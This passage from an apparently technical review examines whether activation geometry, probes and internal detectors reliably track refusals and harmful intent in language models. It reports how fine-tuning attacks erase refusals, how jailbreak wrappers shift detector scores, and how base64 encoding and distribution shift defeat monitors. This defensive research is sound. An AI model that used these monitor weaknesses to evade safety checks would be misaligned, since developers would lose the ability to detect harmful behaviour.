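After supervised replay, Llama's recomputed direction was barely related to whether the model refused, so a developer monitoring that direction could not have learned much about the model's refusals.

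### Preserving the geometry during training

Training changes a model's activations and its behaviour at the same time, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one causes the other. A stronger test would keep the refusal geometry fixed during training and check whether the model still refuses.

*RefusalGuard*, by Asif and Amiri (2026), comes close to this. The method freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations at chosen layers. Before training, it computes a few perpendicular directions that are linked to refusal in the original model. If δ is an edit and P is the projection onto those directions, training minimises

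task loss + λ × average of ‖Pδ‖²

λ controls the strength of the penalty. If the only refusal direction is the first axis, the edit (0.3, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.09 before multiplication by λ, while the equally long edit (0, 0.5) has none. The model can therefore change freely as long as the edits avoid the refusal directions.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models on 10 harmful examples and tested them on three collections of harmful requests. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was between 69% and 75% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, and between 0.9% and 2.0% with RefusalGuard. The results for Gemma 2 9B were similar.

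These versions differ in two ways. RefusalGuard edits activations instead of weights, and it applies the penalty. The right control is the same editing method without the penalty. Asif and Amiri include this control when they track one Llama model through training, and the model's refusals weaken in much the same way as with LoRA. That result supports their explanation, but their main benchmark comparison omits the control. A useful second control would penalise an equal number of random directions, to show whether the refusal directions matter or whether any such restriction protects the model.

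In the tracking experiment, the geometry changes as attack success rises. This alone is weak evidence, because many other quantities also change steadily during training.

A more serious doubt is that the harm ratings don't seem to fit the reported attack success rate, which is almost exactly the share of replies that were not refusals. On the same three collections, a separate rating gave between 21% and 35% of RefusalGuard's replies a harm score at or near the maximum. On one of them, DirectHarm4, 98% of the Llama model's replies were counted as refusals, but 33% were rated highly harmful. Both figures can be right only if many apparent refusals contained harmful help. A competing method, RepBend, had a higher attack success rate on that collection (10.5% against 2.0%) but a smaller share of highly harmful replies (26.5% against 33%).

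The Llama model also had lower general ability with RefusalGuard than with LoRA, solving 67% of a set of maths problems rather than 76%. RefusalGuard may well preserve refusals, but the harm measures conflict and controls are missing, so it is hard to tell whether the geometry is the reason.

### Varied refusals and stable rank

Other work examines how the refusal direction arises in training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) starts from the first token of the refusals in the training data. Suppose that a training example's refusal begins with token r. Consider a gradient step applied directly to the final activation. It would move that activation in the direction

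wᵣ − μ

where wᵣ is the token's output embedding and μ is the average embedding, as in the Token Constraint Bound. If nearly every refusal begins with "I", nearly every example pushes towards the same embedding. This would help to explain why refusals on very different subjects share one direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. Stable rank is lower when the rows line up more closely along a single direction. It is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the number that begin with the most common token. The value is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", 2 if half of them do, and 4 if they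 are split equally among four openings.

Changes to the weights also affect earlier layers, so variety in the first token does not necessarily produce variety in the activations. Labunets tested whether it does in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. More varied openings were associated with higher stable rank in both the gradients and the resulting changes in activations, and with refusals that were harder to eliminate by removing a single direction.

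Direction removal tests robustness to only one attack. A higher stable rank can also come from a weaker distinction between harmful and harmless requests. To compute stable rank for refusals, Labunets subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the activation for each harmful request. If this leaves (3, 1) and (3, −1), the stable rank is 1.1. If it leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), the stable rank is 2, but only because the part that the two requests share has shrunk from 3 to 1. A developer who uses stable rank would also need to check how often the model refuses with its activations unaltered.

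This account might explain why Llama's refusals survived direction removal after supervised replay. The replay data contained written refusals from a public dataset, while distillation kept the model close to its own predictions. If the written refusals opened in more varied ways than Llama's own, the account would predict the difference that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found. Counting the opening tokens would be an easy first check.

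### Which measures tracked behaviour

The evidence for each measure depends on the model and on what the researchers counted as behaviour.

| Measure | Where it tracked behaviour | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Distance tables, CKA and Procrustes distance | Sentiment accuracy under noise, in 26 embedding models and 15 language models | Raju did not test refusals |
| Displacement within chosen directions | Granite Guardian, roughly | WildGuard |
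| CKA with the original model | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard |
| Fisher score | Granite Guardian | WildGuard after plain fine-tuning |
| Similarity to the original refusal direction | Llama 3 8B after plain fine-tuning or distillation | Llama 3 8B after supervised replay; Mistral 7B |

None of these measures has reliably tracked refusals across several models. Their most defensible use is to flag when to repeat behavioural tests, particularly after training on data without safety examples. A small drift does not justify skipping those tests, given what happened to WildGuard.

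A developer could test whether geometry also predicts which refusals are lost by measuring each harmful request's position before training, then checking whether the requests closest to the refusal boundary are the ones that later draw harmful replies. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released the individual replies and the judge's labels for every stage, but not the weights of their trained models. Researchers could still run this test without repeating the training, because the original models needed to compute the starting positions are public.

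## Control experiments on the measurement itself

Every score in these studies depends on measurement choices, such as the token position, layer, zero point and threshold used for the activations. A different choice can change the conclusion even with the same model and prompts, as it did with noise seeds, perturbation sizes and kinds of margin. Several 2026 studies test such choices with control experiments, which change one part of the measurement and keep the rest fixed.

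### A fixed reading point

Suppose a detector reads attention weights at the tokens of the user's message, and a wrapper adds tokens to that message that push the original request to a later position. If the score then falls, the model may represent the request as less harmful, or the detector may just be reading a different position.

Luo and colleagues avoid this by inserting three artificial token vectors into the system message, which comes before the user's text. They learned these vectors from other prompts, and the vectors don't correspond to words. For each attention head, they record how much weight the last position of the prompt gives to the three inserted positions. A model such as Llama processes each token using only the text before it, so a wrapper in the user's message can't change the activations at the inserted positions, only the weight the last position gives them.

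The attention weight on the inserted vectors can fall just because the prompt is longer. The attention weights from one position add up to 1, so any weight on extra text leaves less for the rest. Wrapping cut the total weight on the system message from 0.383 to 0.225, although the message always had 13 tokens. To correct for this, the researchers divided the weight on the inserted vectors by the total weight on the system message. A fall from 0.038 to 0.023 would then count as no change, because each is about 10% of the corresponding total.

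Successful attacks still tended to score below failed ones after this correction. With a classifier retrained on the corrected weights, the AUROC for outcomes was 0.351, up from 0.220. The interval still excludes 0.5, so competition for attention does not explain the whole reversal, but it may explain part of it.

Inserting vectors also changed whether the model refused on 7.5% of 200 test prompts, so Luo and colleagues generated every reply in their main results without the vectors. They also computed a score from the system message with nothing inserted. Its AUROC for outcomes was 0.149, so the insertion did not cause the reversal.

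In a separate check on 300 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time without the vectors and 17.7% with them. When the researchers reran the unmodified model with a different number of prompts processed at once, which affects only rounding, the rate was 21.7%. The difference between the two unmodified runs gives a rough idea of how much the rate can vary from rounding alone.

### Larger responses and better rankings

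Training made the inserted vectors attract far more attention. To check whether the extra attention improved detection, Luo and colleagues compared these vectors with random vectors of the same lengths on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Model | Response, learned vectors | Response, random vectors | AUROC, learned | AUROC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.008 | 0.046 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
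| Mistral | 2.054 | 0.124 | 0.964 | 0.906 |
| Qwen | 0.802 | 0.030 | 0.932 | 0.896 |

The learned vectors produced a response at least 16 times as large, but the AUROC rose by no more than 0.06, and on Llama it fell slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every response by 16 would not change it. A stronger response improves the ranking only if the gap between the classes grows faster than the spread within them.

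Luo and colleagues also found that training for a wider gap on the original data could push the AUROC on new data towards chance. A plot showing a large response is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

### Separation and relevance at each layer

How easily a layer separates two groups of prompts can be a poor guide to which layer to use, although researchers often choose layers this way. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-VL-27B on three wordings of each of 108 messages. A simple classifier, which assigned each activation to the nearest group average, identified the wording of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer, including layer 1.

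Any rewording changes the activations at every layer, so the difference may have nothing to do with refusal. To test this, Xu and colleagues computed a direction at each layer from the average activations of refused and answered prompts, then used it to rank prompts left out of the calculation. The AUROC for refusal first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

A layer's activations can predict refusal without having much influence on it, so the researchers also used activation patching. They took 13 cases in which the model refused one wording but answered another with the same meaning. One layer at a time, they copied the activations at the last two positions of the refused wording into the model's run on the answered wording. The table shows how much of the difference between the two wordings' first-token logits each patch removed.

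| Layer | Median share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | 3% or less |
| 33 | 13% |
| 37 | 40% |
| 48 | 60% |
| 51–60 | 87–89% |
| 64 | 100% |

The wordings were separable from layer 1, refusal was predictable from about layer 31, and patching had most of its effect only from about layer 50. A developer who chose a layer only by how well it separated the wordings could easily pick one where activations predict refusal poorly.

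Early layers may matter more than their small effects suggest, because the patch covered only two positions and an early layer may hold useful information elsewhere in the prompt that later layers move to the end. The 100% effect at layer 64 is automatic, because the last layer's activation determines the logits. Choosing the layer with the largest effect would therefore always select the last one.

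*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (Karamat, Hassan and Chamon, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in the part of a model that processes images. Its later layers clearly separated safe images from unsafe ones, but shifting activations along the separating direction in those layers barely changed how often the model refused unsafe images. Shifts in earlier layers had a large effect. The comparison between layers is inexact because the size of each shift depended on the activation's existing position along the direction, so the same setting could produce a larger shift in one layer than in another.

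### The angle between two random groups

Researchers sometimes argue that a model represents two kinds of danger differently, on the grounds that the directions for them are far apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about instructions for household robots in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*. The two kinds are openly dangerous instructions, such as "ignite the curtain", and instructions that use harmless words but have dangerous physical effects, such as "microwave an egg".

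One probe was trained to separate 300 safe instructions from 113 openly dangerous ones, and another to separate the same safe instructions from 187 physically dangerous ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' directions were 76.3° apart. Identical directions would be at 0° and unrelated ones at about 90°, so the two kinds of danger look almost unrelated.

To find out what angle the method produces when two groups don't differ in kind, the researchers pooled the 300 unsafe instructions and split them at random into groups of 113 and 187. They trained two probes exactly as before and repeated the whole procedure 200 times. The angle between the probes averaged 60.4°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°.

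An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of two parts of length 1. One part is the same in both probes and reflects real danger, while the other fits accidents of that probe's own training examples. In a space with about 2,000 dimensions, the accidental parts will be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. Each sum then has a length of √2, and the cosine of the angle between them is

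1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

which is the cosine of 60°. Two probes for the same thing can therefore be 60° apart just because each has too few examples for so many dimensions.

The 76° angle should therefore be compared with 60°, not 0°, which leaves an effect of about 16°. That is still ten standard deviations, and none of the 200 random splits reached 76°, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the effect.

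Vocabulary is a more plausible source of the 16°. Wang and colleagues divided the unsafe instructions using a list of 25 keywords. "Break" appears in 34 of the 113 openly dangerous instructions and "drop" in 29. A random split spreads such words over both groups, so it can't show how much they contribute. A stricter control would keep the groups the same size but divide the instructions by words unrelated to the kind of danger, such as the names of rooms.

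The result also depends on how researchers compute the directions. The table compares the angle between probes with the angle between differences of means for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Angle between probes | Angle between differences of means |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 75.9° | 49.1° |
| 7B | 74.2° | 54.6° |
| 14B | 71.6° | 63.2° |
| 32B | 71.9° | 67.7° |

Larger models separate the two kinds of danger slightly less when measured by the probes, but much more when measured by the means. Both trends are hard to interpret because the angle from random groups could also change with model size, and Wang and colleagues ran the random splits only for probes on the 3B model.

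### Labels with no physical meaning

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Wang and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 instructions to put an object in a certain place. They arranged the 650 combinations of object and place so that the danger depended on the combination and could not be predicted from the object or the place alone. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.497, as expected if single words are uninformative.

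They then gave the combinations new labels that had nothing to do with physics but kept the same balance, and trained the probe again.

| Test | Word frequencies | Probe, real labels | Probe, reassigned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions split at random | 0.497 | 0.905 | 0.735 |
| Whole combinations held out | 0.254 | 0.718 | 0.398 |

With a random split, the probe scored 0.735 on meaningless labels. It could memorize these labels because the same combinations appeared in both the training and test data, in different sentences. Much of its 0.905 score on real labels may therefore also come from memorization.

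Holding out whole combinations prevents this, but it also pushes some scores below 0.5 because the data are balanced. Suppose an object appears in ten combinations, five of them dangerous. If a dangerous one is held out, only four of the other nine are dangerous, so a classifier that relies on the object's name leans towards "safe", which is wrong. The same effect applies to the reassigned labels, so 0.398 is a better baseline than 0.5 for the probe's score of 0.718.

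This is still good evidence that the activations contain some information about physical danger. The 0.718 figure may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the layer using the random split, which included the combinations they later held out.

### Subtracting what all images share

When a direction is computed from one kind of input, a score of zero along it may not be meaningful for another kind. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed refusal directions from text and applied them to images. In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe images both scored strongly towards refusal. Image input seemed to shift activations in that direction regardless of what the image showed.

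They estimated this shared shift by averaging the model's activations on randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. They then subtracted that average from every image's activation, a step called centring. In an invented example, the refusal direction is the first axis and the average activation for the coloured images is (10, 4).

| | Raw activation | Cosine with refusal direction | Centred activation | Cosine with refusal direction |
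|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | (9, 5) | 0.87 | (−1, 1) | −0.71 |
| Unsafe image | (11, 5) | 0.91 | (1, 1) | 0.71 |

Before centring, both images point towards refusal and their cosines differ by 0.04. After centring, the cosines have opposite signs and differ by 1.41. D'Incà and colleagues measure separation by averaging this difference over many images, and this average rose after centring in the three models they examined.

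But the positions along the axis differ by 2 both before and after centring. Centring subtracts the same vector from every activation, which can't change their order along a fixed direction, so an AUROC computed from those positions would stay the same. Centring matters when a method uses the zero point or the angle.

D'Incà and colleagues' steering method does use the zero point, because it pushes an activation further towards refusal only if the activation's position is above zero. They tested the method with and without centring by asking five models to describe safe and unsafe images.

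| Model | Safe images refused, raw | Safe images refused, centred | Unsafe images refused, raw | Unsafe images refused, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0% | 1.3% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 99.2% | 7.3% | 97.1% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 63.9% | 10.3% | 72.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.8% | 2.2% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 66.4% | 51.1% |

Without centring, Molmo2 refused nearly everything, so its 97.1% refusal rate for unsafe images doesn't show whether the method detects danger. Centring reduced refusals of safe images in all five models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe images in four of them. Eight coloured images were enough to produce most of the benefit.

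The geometry poorly predicted how often a model refused safe images. Of the three models whose activations the researchers examined, Gemma had the strongest shared shift towards refusal, yet without centring it refused only 4.0% of safe images. The researchers may have examined a different layer from the one they steered, which could explain some of the mismatch.

### Comparisons within each class

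A large shared component also makes all activations look similar. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11° apart, but after subtracting (10, 0) they point in opposite directions. An angle of 11° between the activations for a safe and an unsafe image therefore means little until we know the typical angle between those for two safe images or two unsafe ones.

At each layer, Karamat and colleagues took the average angle between safe and unsafe images and subtracted the average angle between pairs of safe images. They then repeated the calculation, this time subtracting the average angle between pairs of unsafe images. They looked for layers where both differences were positive, meaning that images from different classes were further apart than images from the same class.

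The two results can disagree. In early vision layers of InternVL2.5-4B, the excess over unsafe pairs was negative, so unsafe images differed more from one another than from safe images. If the average angle is 30° between safe images, 50° between unsafe images and 40° between the classes, the excess is 10° over safe pairs, which looks like separation, but −10° over unsafe pairs. Two classes with the same mean but different spread would produce this pattern.

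The squared distance between the class averages exactly equals the average squared distance between the classes minus the mean of the two within-class averages. Angles follow this rule only approximately, but it shows why we can mistake greater variety among unsafe images for separation if we compare between-class pairs with safe pairs alone.

### Rankings, probabilities and thresholds on new data

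When scores shift on new data but keep their order, the AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold can fail, as it did for the invented detector in the first section. Predicted probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose a detector is run on a new source of prompts and gives the harmless ones a 0.01 or 0.02 probability of being harmful and the harmful ones 0.3 or 0.4. The AUROC is 1, but 0.3 and 0.4 are far too low, because every prompt with those scores is harmful.

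Luo and colleagues measured these failures separately for their harmful-intent score. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect F1 is 1. The last column shows results after moving the threshold using some labelled prompts from the new data.

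| Test prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, threshold of 0.5 | F1, threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell by 0.135 and F1 by 0.366. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, but the two falls aren't directly comparable because the measures have different scales. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.678, so the wrong threshold accounts for about a third of the fall in F1.

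The rest reflects a weaker ranking and a different mix of prompts. F1 drops when harmful prompts are rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the flags, while AUROC doesn't depend on the mix. When the researchers gave harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, the threshold that was best on the original source scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796. A moderate threshold therefore carried over well for this score, but for another internal score in the same test, the carried-over threshold gave 0.420 where 0.725 was possible.

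Strict thresholds did worse. Luo and colleagues set one to flag 1% of 500 harmless prompts, so its position depended on about five of them. It flagged 1.2% of new harmless prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak, it flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts and caught 3% of harmful ones, when a correctly placed threshold would have caught 25%. Tehabsim and colleagues instead found far more false alarms than intended. A filter for ordinary traffic usually needs a strict threshold, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will flag too many prompts or too few.

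Recalibration helped only in some cases. A correction fitted on prompts from the original source lowered the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009 on that source and from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak. But it raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171 on English prompts that had gone through a translation system, where the ranking was still excellent (0.987).

Larger changes to the text destroyed the ranking. When Luo and colleagues encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts, for example in base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance. Encoding only the harmful prompts hid this failure, giving an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. In that test, a simple measure of character variety, which used no language model, reached at least 0.997, so the score could have been detecting the encoding.

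The classifier that turns measurements into a score can also affect whether a ranking holds when the data shift. Logistic regression and the set of decision trees that Luo and colleagues used both had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original source. Across the shifted data, logistic regression averaged 0.55 and the trees averaged 0.75.

On Japanese translations, even the trees scored only 0.228. The translation system had made the prompts unusually alike. Luo and colleagues point out that reversing the score would give 0.772, close to the French result. But a developer without labels for the new prompts would not know to reverse it, so 0.228 is the more realistic figure. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues do not reverse their own below-chance results.

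### What to report

Researchers who propose an activation-based safety signal should report:

- the token position they read, and whether the result holds at a position that a wrapper can't move;
- AUROC alongside any claim that a method strengthens the model's response;
- how well each layer predicts refusals and what happens when they intervene there, as well as how well it separates the prompts;
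- the angle between directions from random groups of the same sizes, next to any angle between directions for two kinds of harm;
- the probe's score on reassigned labels, with related prompts kept on the same side of the split;
- results before and after centring, with distances within both classes as well as between them;
- AUROC, calibration error, and detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance, all on new data with a stated mix of prompts and any transformation applied to both classes.
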